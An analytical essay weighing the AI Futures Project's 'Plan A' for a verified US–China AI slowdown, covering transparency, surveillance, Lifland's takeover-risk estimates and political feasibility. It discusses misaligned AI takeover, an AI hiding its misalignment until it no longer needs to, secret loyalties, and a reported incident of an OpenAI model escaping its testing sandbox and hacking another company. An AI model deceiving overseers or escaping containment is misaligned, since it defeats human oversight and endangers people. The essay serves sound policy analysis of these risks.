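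Cotra works at METR and had just finished its report on the risk of losing control of AI, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supplied information. METR had to explain in advance why each thing it wanted to publish was closely connected to misalignment. It could ask whether any model reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said none did. It could not make an open-ended request such as "describe your training process in detail", so it had little chance of finding a danger it had not already thought of. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the material.

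A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. If the research were public, outside scientists could examine it themselves and discuss their findings with anyone.

Cotra thinks transparency would also make rules easier to enforce. Many AI companies say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on the reasoning their models write out, but several have trained on it by accident. "Too much" is hard to define in a regulation, but if researchers at rival companies could watch the training, they would have the expertise and the motive to object when a company broke the spirit of the rule. Transparency would also make it much harder for a company to build a secret loyalty into an AI that a government or an army might depend on.

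She admits that this is asking a great deal. It would wipe out some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects something more limited, based on outside auditors, and METR is working to develop a prototype of it.

A reader of the launch post questioned whether enforcement would be simple, using a hypothetical example. India's leading company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics begin to suspect that the model has also become smarter, although standard benchmarks don't show it. They think the paper is too vague to reproduce, so they write to the American regulator. That regulator is already handling complaints that the European AI is biased and the Brazilian one too persuasive, and it also has to defend American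 companies against accusations from China and India.

Cotra's claim that compliance would be almost trivial to check applies once people have agreed that a practice is dangerous. In this example they haven't agreed, and they can't tell whether the company has published everything. Open research would make the argument better informed, but the members would still need a way to settle it, which Plan A leaves vague.

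### Publishing cannot be undone

Another reader of the launch post argued against total research transparency because, unlike secrecy, it can't be reversed once the research is published. Well-informed people disagree about whether openness or tight security is safer, so the reader thought governments should prefer a policy they could amend. This is a particular difficulty for Plan A, which aims to keep progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, governments could destroy the new data centres, but everyone would still have the algorithms.

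How much this matters depends on what people can do with an algorithm and little hardware. Some readers expected researchers to find a method so efficient that a modest computer could run a superhuman AI. If the researchers published it, tracing 98.5 per cent of the chips would not help. Another worried that new techniques would make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, much more dangerous.

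Plan A concedes that algorithms are hard to contain because they are information, and that under total research transparency "we aren't even trying" to contain them. The Consortium instead tries to slow their discovery, expecting companies to put less effort into finding algorithms they cannot keep to themselves. Some progress also spreads slowly even when it is public, because it consists of software designed for particular chips or huge libraries of training environments.

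The argument about incentives is not very convincing. Google freely published the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on, and one reader pointed out that researchers had also given away most of the earlier advances. A company may also profit from using a discovery first, even if its rivals can read about it.

The argument about hardware is stronger. One defender of the plan estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, in which case most published research would be of little use to someone without a data centre. But a single discovery from the other 10 per cent might be enough to let them train dangerous AI. Alexander accepts that trustless deals will become impossible once people can do this on the sort of hardware a university has. He would delay that point where it is easy to, and complete the plan before it arrives.

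### Surveillance and open-weight models

Plan A puts nearly all powerful chips in data centres that governments monitor, so some critics describe it as a plan for mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the simplest version of this criticism. The rules mainly cover specialised chips such as the H100, which costs $40,000, and nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. People couldn't easily get around the rules by combining hundreds of smaller chips either, because delays and limited memory make each one much less useful than you would expect from its raw computing power.

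This does not address the worry about conversations, because people use the most capable AIs by sending messages to a data centre, whatever device they type on. American officials can already compel a company to hand over recorded conversations if they have good reason to suspect wrongdoing. One commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that Plan A would go considerably further by giving the government access to the hardware itself, so that an official could read conversations improperly without first lying to a company.

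Plan A also bans open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines. Few people do this at home, but the critique's author pointed out that a medium-sized company can run such a model on its own servers, and that some firms sell access to open models with strong privacy protections. The author compared this to encryption, which most people never think about. When a reasonable number of people use encryption, using it does not look suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to.

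A defender of the plan replied that competition might protect privacy. If dozens of companies have similar models and the rules prevent them from competing on capability, privacy becomes one of the few ways they can compete. European governments might also insist on strong safeguards, because they would want to use a European AI for state secrets without their neighbours reading them. The critic doubted that governments would extend such protection to foreign citizens, and was not reassured by a choice between European, Chinese and American regulators.

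The critic agreed that open-weight models were unlikely to remain available throughout an intelligence explosion, with or without Plan A, because governments would probably ban them, but saw no reason to stop fighting for them. On this view, the ban is still a drawback of Plan A, but most of the alternatives would probably lead to a ban too.

One author wrote that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban and with companies deleting far more conversations instead of storing them. But this concession could be dangerous. When a reader suggested that terrorists would then use open models to engineer pandemics, an author replied that they probably would eventually, and that the defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. The author must have a lot of confidence in those defences to accept that risk.

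The same author asked critics to compare Plan A with what would happen without a deal. In that case, fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI, and the public would know much less about how they trained it. The author thought that surveillance would also be worse, and that only a complete shutdown of AI development could plausibly be safer in this respect.

Another commenter thought this overlooked who would be making the deal. For any plan that protects ordinary people's privacy, the commenter argued, there is a very similar plan that doesn't and that would give the negotiating governments more power, so why would China choose the one with the protections? The author answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous than one dictator. That is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race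 that a single company or government wins, but it doesn't explain why the privacy rules would survive the negotiations.

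## What "the least bad plan we currently know of" claims

The author who defended Plan A on privacy asked what would happen without a deal, and the AI Futures Project defends the whole plan in the same way. "Least bad" in the subtitle means that Plan A is better than the alternatives, not that any of them is safe. The least bad plan can still be more likely to fail than to succeed, and it can also have little chance of being adopted. Hamamoto reports that the authors put the chance that Plan A happens at 3 to 15 per cent.

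The plan's front page states a higher aim, which is to advocate "something that is actually good". The AI Futures Project suspects that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the dangers of the race and continue anyway, perhaps because each sees himself as a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival executive. It accepts that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but refuses to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of human extinction or global dictatorship.

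"Least bad" and "actually good" seem to conflict. The authors probably mean that Plan A aims for a good future but may well not achieve it. The executives could say the same, since they presumably hope for a good future too. The two sides differ more in the options they compare. An executive who takes the race for granted only has to look better than the other racers, whereas the authors also consider ending the race, which only governments can do. An employee of an AI company could agree that Plan A is the least bad plan for the United States and still have to decide whether their own employer is the lesser evil.

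The words "we currently know of" limit the claim to plans that people have thought of so far. Plan A asks critics to compare it with the best existing plans, "if they can find any", rather than with a pleasant fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. According to SmarterX, Kokotajlo wrote on X that Plan A was "our current best guess" and that he hoped a better plan would exist before it was too late. He wanted people to adopt Plan A's best ideas and discard its worst.

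Comparing a proposal with its alternatives is a fair way to judge it when doing nothing is also dangerous. But if the other plans are poor, beating them doesn't prove much, so it matters which plans the authors compared and how much better Plan A was.

### Lifland's estimates

Lifland tried to measure this in *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement to *Plan A* whose figures Hamamoto's guide reports. Besides Plan A, the authors describe these courses for the United States:

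- Plan B sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer American lead on safety.
- Plan C+ buys time for safety through regulation at home, without sabotage.
- Plan C relies on the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety, without domestic regulation.
- Plan D races at nearly full speed, with at least 1 per cent of resources going to safety.
- Plan S halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years.

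Lifland assumes that the United States starts attempting each plan in early 2029. For each plan, he estimates the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, the chance of a great future, and the length of takeoff, measured from the Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over. Each estimate is his median across the different ways the plan could be implemented, whether well or badly.

| Plan | Takeoff | Avoids misaligned takeover | Great future | Great future once takeover is avoided |
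|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 58% |
| B | about 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| C+ | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 56% |
| C | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| D | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |

The last column, which is not Lifland's own, divides his chance of a great future by his chance of avoiding takeover. This assumes that a future in which misaligned AIs have taken over can't be a great one. The range for Plan B's takeoff reflects two versions of the plan, about two years if America uses only cyberattacks and interference with supply chains, and about three if it also uses physical force.

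Plan S has no row in the table, although the authors say it might be better than Plan A. In the supplement, Lifland puts it first among the plans that might be competitive with Plan A. So the estimates compare Plan A only with plans the authors already consider clearly worse. They recommend Plan A over a shutdown for a separate reason: they expect a shutdown deal to break down eventually.

### Where the advantage comes from

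A great future is 4.2 times as likely under Plan A as under Plan D, at 42 per cent against 10. To reach one, the world must avoid a misaligned takeover and then also do well with the AI it controls, so the chance of a great future is the product of two chances:

- Under Plan A, 0.72 × 0.58 = 0.42.
- Under Plan D, 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10.

Dividing 0.72 by 0.25 gives 2.9, dividing 0.58 by 0.40 gives 1.5, and multiplying the two before rounding gives the 4.2. Most of Plan A's advantage over a race therefore comes from keeping control of the AIs, and the rest from what people do once they have kept it. The split is approximate because Lifland's figures are medians, and the ratio of two medians is not necessarily the median of the ratio.

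By the same calculation, a great future is 1.7 times as likely under Plan A as under Plan C+, almost entirely because the world is 1.6 times as likely to avoid takeover. If the world avoids takeover, the chance of a great future is 58 per cent under Plan A and 56 per cent under Plan C+. Yet much of Plan A is meant to stop a few people from gaining control of everyone's future, which is one reason it publishes the research and lets dozens of companies reach the frontier. If these measures work, one would expect them to make a difference of more than two percentage points.

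Rounding could account for some of this. If Lifland rounded Plan C+'s 25 per cent to the nearest five, his unrounded figure could be anywhere from 22.5 to 27.5 per cent, which would put the chance of a great future after avoiding takeover between 50 and 61 per cent. Selection may also matter, because Plan C+ probably avoids takeover mainly in worlds where alignment turns out to be fairly easy or the government is unusually competent, and such worlds would tend to do well afterwards. Plan A would also avoid takeover in some harder worlds, which would lower its average. Even so, Lifland's figures are not good evidence that Plan A's protections against concentrated power add much to what domestic regulation would achieve.

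### The risk that remains

Lifland estimates that if the United States attempts Plan A, there is a 28 per cent chance of a misaligned takeover and a 30 per cent chance that humans keep control but still don't get a great future. Even the recommended plan therefore has a 58 per cent chance of falling short of a great future, by his estimate.

The 30 per cent presumably covers outcomes as different as a dictatorship, a ruinous war and a merely disappointing future. The mix depends largely on how high the standard for "great" is. Plan A is much better than 42 per cent suggests if most of these futures are decent, and worse than 72 per cent suggests if most are dictatorships. The 42 per cent is also easy to misread, and Hamamoto's first version gave it as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, which he later corrected.

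The other authors are about as worried as Lifland. Their individual estimates of the risk of takeover under Plan A range from 19 to 30 per cent. In the plan's FAQ, they concede that "even a good implementation will incur significant existential risk".

In his July interview, as summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, though he considers every alternative worse. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills the player about 17 per cent of the time.

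His 15 per cent is lower than any of the takeover risks in the supplement, though a takeover would surely be a catastrophe. He may have meant something narrower, such as extinction, which a takeover might not cause. Or he may have assumed Plan A would be run well, while the supplement's estimates also allow for bad implementations. Either way, these risks are very high by the standards of any other technology, and the authors accept them only because they think the world already faces much higher ones. Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions the AIs are more likely than not to turn on us. Lifland puts the chance of takeover in a race at 75 per cent.

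Someone more pessimistic than the authors might not think Plan A reduces the risk enough to be worth recommending. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98 per cent if AI companies kept advancing in anything like their present way. The reader admitted to only skimming the plan, but saw little protection in letting the public and governments watch the research and object to parts of it. One of the authors replied that they had included Plan S because it was a serious proposal. For this reader, Plan A may well be less bad than a race, but it is nowhere near sufficient.

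### What the recommendation rests on

Lifland describes himself as "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. In the supplement, he warns that the estimates are rough guesses and that the recommendation depends on their high-level takeaways rather than their specifics.

If the numbers don't support the recommendation, the argument for more time has to. Kokotajlo gave several reasons in the July interview why a few months would not be enough for alignment:

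- A clever misaligned AI might notice that it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for the worst failures and fix them as they appear.
- AI will probably go through several changes of design before superintelligence, and some of them may force developers to stop and start again.
- Safety measures have costs of their own, as seat belts and airbags do, and some of these costs are delays.

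He isn't sure that a decade would be enough either. He thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He thinks success is plausible if, within that decade, people build human-level AI researchers that are honest and actually aligned, then run a billion of them at a hundred times human speed for a few years. His argument therefore depends on a first generation of AIs that people can trust to help with the next. According to 80,000 Hours, he said that humanity would probably solve the problem with enough time if governments did Plan A really well, but that, all things considered, he does not expect humanity to solve it in time.

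Lifland's supplement estimates how much more safety research the extra years would allow. Under Plan D, safety research gets 500,000 H100-equivalent-years of compute (one is the compute an H100 chip provides in a year) and 200 researcher-years. Under Plan A it gets 100 billion H100-equivalent-years and a million researcher-years, which is 200,000 times as much compute and 5,000 times as much labour. Yet the risk of takeover falls only from 75 to 28 per cent.

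Lifland must think either that additional research soon stops helping much, or that many attempts at Plan A would go wrong before the research could help. A government would want to know which, because in the first case several of Plan A's six years may add little safety, while in the second the government should put more effort into making the deal last.

Alignment is only part of the case for Plan A. AI 2040 also predicts that a race would hand enormous power to a few people and make a world war more likely. Someone who thought alignment was easy could still prefer Plan A for these reasons, but the comparison with domestic regulation would then be much closer, at least on Lifland's figures.

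### How the authors differ

The authors agree much more about Plan A than about the alternatives. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover differ by only 11 points under Plan A, but under Plan D, which is a race, they range from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Greenblatt). Kokotajlo therefore thinks avoiding takeover is at least seven times as likely under Plan A as under Plan D, while Greenblatt thinks it is at most one and a half times as likely. Both recommend Plan A, but Kokotajlo's estimates make the recommendation far more urgent.

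They also disagree about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70 per cent, Lifland and Dean at about 50, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20. These estimates come from the main text of *Plan A*, but Lifland puts the chance at 60 per cent in his own supplement, perhaps because the main text describes a better version of Plan C than his median one. Still, his two estimates differ by ten points, as much as Plans B and C differ in his table, so the table can't really show which of Plans B, C+ and C is best.

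Greenblatt's figures are harder to interpret. The lowest takeover risk that any of the authors gave for Plan A was 19 per cent, almost the same as his 20 per cent for Plan C. Taken literally, these figures imply that he would see hardly any gain in control over AI from replacing a few months of caution at one company with a treaty between the United States and China. The two figures probably rest on different assumptions. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already used similar letters for plans that required different amounts of political will. Its Plan A had strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under that plan and at 75 per cent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort.

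If he still believed the 7 per cent estimate, Plan A would remove about two-thirds of the risk he sees in Plan C. The rise to at least 19 per cent might mean that he has become more pessimistic, or only that the supplement includes badly run versions of the plan. Either way, readers can't compare these probabilities without knowing how well each estimate assumes governments will behave.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

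Nobody can check estimates like these against experience. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* by comparing its dated predictions with what happened, but at most one of these plans will happen, and only once. If the United States attempted Plan A, either success or losing control of its AIs would be compatible with Lifland's 72 per cent. The authors' agreement isn't strong evidence either, since they developed the plan together, and people who thought it a bad idea would probably not have spent a year on it.

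The ranking of the plans is more reliable than the probabilities, because many possible mistakes would affect every plan. If alignment is harder than Lifland thinks, every figure in his second column is too high, but Plan A probably still beats Plan D. Lifland would have to have overestimated Plan A by 22 points, and Plan B not at all, for the two to tie on avoiding takeover.

Such mistakes are possible because Plan A depends on things the other plans don't need. Inspectors have to find nearly all the chips, and two hostile governments have to keep their agreement for many years. If Lifland is too optimistic about either, the error inflates only his figures for Plan A. Arguing over how long the deal would last is therefore much more useful than arguing over whether he should have written 72 or 65 per cent.

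Lifland's estimates also compare only plans that a government has already begun to attempt, whereas people who want to influence policy have to consider how much a campaign could change what the government attempts. By his figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.32 percentage points to the chance of a great future, and moving it from Plan D to Plan C+ adds 0.15. A campaign for domestic regulation would therefore do as much good as a campaign for Plan A if it shifted a little more than twice as much probability. The two campaigns need not compete, though. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it.

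### The best plan or the best-described plan

Some people who helped with *Plan A* don't think it is the best plan they know of. In a comment on the launch post, a staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that they had worked on the project for many months and considered it a tremendous contribution. They said they had seen better plans for dealing with superintelligence, but none written up in as much detail. They would prefer a shutdown lasting more than 25 years, or a variant of Plan A that slows AI mainly by restricting the supply of chips.

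One of the authors replied that this variant was among roughly five plans competitive with the version in the scenario. This reply and the remark that Plan S might be better make the subtitle a weaker claim than it first appears. The authors are confident that Plan A beats Plans B to D, but they only lean towards it over the other serious candidates.

*Plan A* is also hard to compare with its rivals because it is more detailed. Larsen links to several other proposals, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for a shutdown, an industrial policy from OpenAI and the White House's AI Action Plan. He argues that a plan nobody has worked through is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions. That is a good reason to be wary of a plan that exists only in outline, but it is not evidence that the plan is worse. Critics can object to *Plan A*'s Canadian data centres and citizen's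 dividend of a million dollars, but nobody has yet written the equivalent details of a 25-year shutdown for them to examine.

The alternatives inside *Plan A* don't fill this gap, because its authors wrote them too. One author explained under the launch post that the stories for Plans B and S were less detailed than the main scenario and ended ambiguously. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it means only Plan A has gone through the full test the project recommends. A supporter of Plan S might strengthen it in ways its critics had no reason to look for.

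Kokotajlo's hope for a better plan was still unmet in December. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed whether AI companies were planning to let AIs take charge, as governments gradually do at the end of *Plan A*. Except for not building superintelligence at all, every alternative to handing over control that he had seen either involved something worse or seemed too unstable to last. He thought it would be really good if someone came up with a better plan.

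## Whether Plan A is plausible enough to aim for

Plan A is worth pursuing only if some government might try it. At the launch, the AI Futures Project called it "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who call the deal unrealistic are right that it is somewhat unlikely, but he thinks it is still likely enough to take seriously.

### The authors' odds

Five of the six authors, all except Halstead, have estimated how likely each plan is to happen. Hamamoto gives the range of their estimates as of early October 2026.

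| Plan | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|
| A (verified slowdown) | 3–15% |
| B (sabotage of China) | 8–15% |
| C+ (domestic regulation) | 8–25% |
| C (a lab spends its lead on safety) | 10–20% |
| D (race) | 25–50% |

Plan S, the shutdown, has no row because the authors count it under "Other". All five think a race (Plan D) is at least as likely as any other plan in the table, since the lowest estimate for Plan D equals the highest for any other plan. In July, 80,000 Hours put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 per cent, and that looser description may explain why the figures were higher.

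Kokotajlo is one of the more hopeful authors, and he became more hopeful in July, after an OpenAI model escaped its testing sandbox and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In his Lawfare interview of 3 August, the host said that Kokotajlo had responded by raising his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowering his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures.

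Kokotajlo thought the event was bad news about alignment, and worse than anything *AI 2027* had predicted for 2026. His forecast still improved because the politics were going better than he had expected. About 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. The Trump administration, which used to regard licensing AI as a terrible idea, had used export controls to stop Anthropic deploying a model.

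Kokotajlo took ten points from Plan D and gave Plan A only three, so the other seven must have gone to the remaining plans or to something the authors did not list. A frightening incident makes many responses more likely, not just a treaty with China. His 18 per cent is also above the top of the October range, which is supposed to include his estimate, so either the supplement still used his old estimate or he had lowered it again.

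### The case for trying

The launch post and Kokotajlo's interviews together suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. A race to build it would probably end very badly.
3. The American and Chinese governments could both come to want a deal.
4. If they try for a deal and fail, the more modest plans are still available.

These arguments require only that Plan A has a real chance of success and that the consequences of failure would be tolerable, not that a deal is likely. Somebody who gives Plan A a 5 per cent chance of success could therefore accept all of them.

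### How soon, and how powerful

Besides METR's measurements, Kokotajlo relies on the growth of AI companies' revenue. He estimates that AI able to automate the whole economy could eventually earn about $40 trillion a year, but that its maker would be earning much less when it first built such a system, perhaps $1 trillion or $4 trillion. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach $10 trillion in two years. He doesn't expect this, but he points out that even OpenAI's slower growth, about threefold a year, would lead to enormous revenue by the early 2030s.

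A reader might fairly put little weight on this, because a company could earn a trillion dollars from AIs that do some jobs superbly and others not at all. Kokotajlo makes a stronger argument about the people who expected progress to stop. They said that AIs would not manage causal reasoning, then common sense, then working autonomously, and each time AIs overcame the limitation within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining barrier is that AIs need many more examples than people do to learn a new task. But AI research produces plenty of examples. A company can record thousands of employees at work, have hundreds of thousands of agents run experiments, and see fairly easily which experiments led to better models.

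Lawfare's host raised a more specific doubt with Kokotajlo, citing research by Sayash Kapoor and others in which AIs were not very good at coming up with original research ideas. Kokotajlo replied that *AI 2027* does not show AIs doing this until mid-2027. That is a fair defence of the scenario, but it means that the scenario's good record up to 2026 is weak evidence of whether AIs will be able to do this by then.

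The journalist Timothy B. Lee raises a different objection, one that can't be settled with a graph of progress. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Lee says Plan A seems so implausible to him that he doesn't know where to start. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies something close to omnipotence and people like him who don't. He says each side finds its own view so intuitive that it can hardly believe the other is serious. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee but admits he hasn't found an argument that persuades people who share Lee's view. He also says that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A, because it would impose heavy burdens for no benefit.

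Some of the case for Plan A survives if Lee is right. The AIs in *AI 2027* take over without being omnipotent, and a company whose AIs could do most jobs would have alarming political power even if those AIs couldn't invent astonishing weapons. But Lee's view undermines the urgency. If physical experiments, construction and human institutions limit what a superintelligence can do, a six-month lead may not be decisive. Each government would then have less reason to fear the other's lead, and that fear is much of what is supposed to make them negotiate.

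Kokotajlo's reasons for thinking a race would end badly do not depend on omnipotence either. He objects to relying on a chain of trust, in which each generation of AI aligns the next, because he thinks today's AIs are not aligned and so cannot soundly start the chain. In an earlier interview summarised by Rodriguez, he expected the default course to end in human extinction, because superintelligent AIs could pursue their goals better without people, not because they would hate them. He told Lawfare that other experts put the chance of losing control at only 10 per cent, and that even this is pretty scary.

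The project has also run about 100 war games, most starting a few months before companies automate AI research. Usually the players keep racing until the AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. In one game, the AIs at several companies warned everyone that they might not be able to align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster. These games are decent evidence about how competitive pressure affects people, but not about whether AIs would be misaligned, because the person playing the AIs decides that.

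### Growth of 50 per cent a year

Many critics who accept that AI will become very capable still reject the scenario's economics. According to Hamamoto, the 2032 chapter has real GDP growing by about 50 per cent in one year, while a footnote puts normal American growth at around 3 per cent.

Kokotajlo bases his argument for such growth on how fast the number of workers can increase. Today it grows only as fast as people have children. If machines can do practically everything human workers can, more cheaply, factories can double the number of workers every year or even several times a year. Once machines make up most of the economy, the whole economy grows at that speed.

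But in the scenario, AIs and robots do only about 20 per cent of the labour in 2032, weighted by economic value, and about 85 per cent in 2035. If we assume, very crudely, that output is proportional to labour and that human output stays the same, then raising total output by half in one year would require the machines' contribution to grow from 20 to 70 per cent of the original total. That is three and a half times as much, or nearly two doublings, which is within the range Kokotajlo describes but not at its cautious end.

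The calculation also treats machine labour as a perfect replacement for human labour. If the remaining human work were a bottleneck, extra machines would add less, just as extra AI coders do in *AI 2027* when other parts of the research can't keep up. I think an economist would attack this assumption. Sceptics can accept that AI will be extremely useful and still doubt that everything else can keep pace with it.

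Mowshowitz calls the projections overly optimistic but not crazy, and thinks Plan A would survive much slower growth. This seems right for the safety measures, since inspectors can count chips however fast the economy grows. The politics are less certain. Kokotajlo expects the deal to get stronger each year because each country would have more to lose if it collapsed, and slower growth would give them less to lose. But a country that fell behind would also do so more slowly, and so would have less reason to panic.

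Andy Masley, who reviewed an early version, had no firm view on the economics or on how hard alignment is. He was surprised by how difficult it was to find flaws in the conclusions once he granted the assumptions. His observation fits Plan A's economics quite well, because most of the dispute there is about the assumption that machines can replace people in nearly every job.

### Whether both governments could want a deal

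Kokotajlo gives Americans three separate reasons to want the deal, so that someone who rejects two may still accept the third. The United States could lose control of its AIs, a president or chief executive could use them to become a dictator, or a frightened rival could start a war. He thinks the threat of dictatorship should worry even officials who mainly want to beat China, since they want to beat it partly because America is a democracy.

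The people Kokotajlo finds hardest to convince are those who might become the dictator. He admits that a president or the head of an AI company has some reason to be tempted, but replies that none of them can be sure of winning the struggle. This is a problem because the president would have to propose the deal.

Kokotajlo says China is not interested yet. He thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. As long as they think this way, they will probably refuse. They might change their minds after more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, or when they realise that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives.

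Of these two routes, only fear of losing control would make both governments keener on a deal. As it becomes clearer that America is winning, China becomes more willing to stop but America becomes less willing, as happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is more likely than China to refuse a deal, for much the same reason. So the deal seems to depend mainly on both governments fearing the AIs themselves, and he thinks Chinese leaders currently don't.

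The terms could help a little. Under Plan A, America gives up its lead in algorithms but secures its lead in compute, and Kokotajlo is happy for negotiators to add or remove concessions until both sides are satisfied. He also thinks giving up the algorithms is a smaller sacrifice than it appears, because the companies' security is poor and China is probably getting them anyway. If so, China also gains less from this concession than it appears to.

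Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, which is an old idea. Kokotajlo accepts the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation but thinks AI gives leaders more reason to cooperate, because nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owners and a president can't use them to win a power struggle at home. The comparison is less encouraging in another way, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their arsenals, whereas Plan A would have the leading country help its rivals catch up.

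### What the sceptics of politics say

Mowshowitz's list of common criticisms begins with "America would never do it" and "China would never do it". He answers both with "Not with that attitude", and tells the critics to start working on an alternative if they are right. This may be good advice, but it doesn't make either government more likely to agree. A critic he cites, who writes as Poplicola, thinks the scenario badly underestimates American hostility to China. Poplicola argues that many Americans see foreign authoritarianism as the real existential threat, so they would see a treaty with Beijing as surrender to it.

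Kokotajlo argues more convincingly that people in Washington know what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. One example is the administration's sudden use of export controls against Anthropic. Another is America's alliance with the Soviet Union, which was out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. America and China also agree to shut down their data centres quite often in the war games, though not in most games.

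All of these reversals followed a shock. In the games, the shock is usually a superintelligent AI that has already escaped, and by then it is too late. The examples show that governments can change course very quickly, but not that they will do so before the disaster, as Plan A requires.

A frightened government also might not choose a treaty. The reader of the launch post who suggested that politicians might take over the AI companies argued that a government won't leave superintelligence in private hands if it believes the technology is coming and is extremely dangerous. A government that doesn't believe this, the reader added, has no reason to make a deal with China. The reader cited Prohibition as proof that America is capable of drastic measures, including bad ones. The argument is too simple, since a government could regulate companies heavily without owning them, but the political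 will that Plan A needs could go toward a takeover instead.

Even if both governments want a deal, they might fail to reach one. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling may have left China not knowing where all its chips are. China could then tell the truth about its chips and still be unable to convince American officials that it had no secret project. He would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

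Marius Hobbhahn, who researches AI deception, first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this was because the problem is hard, and that Plan A was still the best plan anyone had. Kokotajlo says that a major deal with China, a serious slowdown by the companies and total research transparency each seem unlikely. If each had a 50 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 12 per cent. His estimate of 18 per cent makes sense only if they tend to happen together. That is reasonable, because a government frightened enough to sign the deal would probably slow its companies as well. It is less obvious that it would make them publish their research.

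### What a failed attempt would cost

Trying for Plan A could use up time, some of America's lead, and political support that might have gone to regulation at home. Kokotajlo himself points out that time could run out, because a company might make a breakthrough and start an intelligence explosion while the negotiators are still talking.

Lifland's estimates illustrate how much this matters, although the calculation is not his. Suppose a president is certain of Plan C+, which has a 25 per cent chance of a great future, and gives it up to try for Plan A, which has a 42 per cent chance. Let *p* be the chance of getting the deal and *f* the percentage chance of a great future if the attempt fails. Trying is better when 42*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) is more than 25, so *p* must be more than (25 − *f*) ÷ (42 − *f*).

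| If the attempt fails, America gets | Chance of a great future after failure | Chance of a deal needed to break even | The same, if Plan A gives only 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan D | 10% | 47% | 60% |
| Plan C | 20% | 23% | 33% |
| Plan C+ | 25% | any chance at all | any chance at all |

A president who cared only about avoiding a misaligned takeover would need slightly lower odds, 43 per cent if failure led to Plan D and 16 per cent if it led to Plan C.

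The result depends heavily on what happens after a failure, and the authors consider more than one possibility. In their short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China come first and fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. America then sabotages China, slows down slightly or races. A failed attempt would do much less harm if domestic rules were already in force and remained so during the talks. This is one reason to start with domestic rules, as Kokotajlo now recommends.

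The authors' 3 to 15 per cent includes all the futures in which no president proposes the deal, so comparing it directly with the 47 per cent would understate the case for trying. Suppose there is a one in three chance that an American government will seriously attempt Plan A. An overall chance of 15 per cent then implies that such an attempt would succeed 45 per cent of the time. An overall chance of 3 per cent implies only 9 per cent, which is too low to justify attempting Plan A instead of Plan C+, unless Plan C+ would still be available afterwards.

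The example also understates the case for Plan A. It treats domestic regulation as certain, but no president can be sure of getting it, and the authors give it at most a 25 per cent chance. Lifland's 42 per cent is for attempts at Plan A, so it may already include some in which China refuses. If it does, the calculation counts those failures twice.

### Whether part of the plan would help

Negotiators might also secure only part of Plan A. Greenblatt, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, says the plan is reasonably robust to partial or low-quality implementation. He thinks verification and very strong transparency are enough to go pretty far, and that a poor version can develop into a better one. If he is right, the choice in the example is too stark. A partial deal that gave even a 30 per cent chance of a great future would be better than Plan C+, so a president who could count on at least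 that would have no reason not to aim for Plan A.

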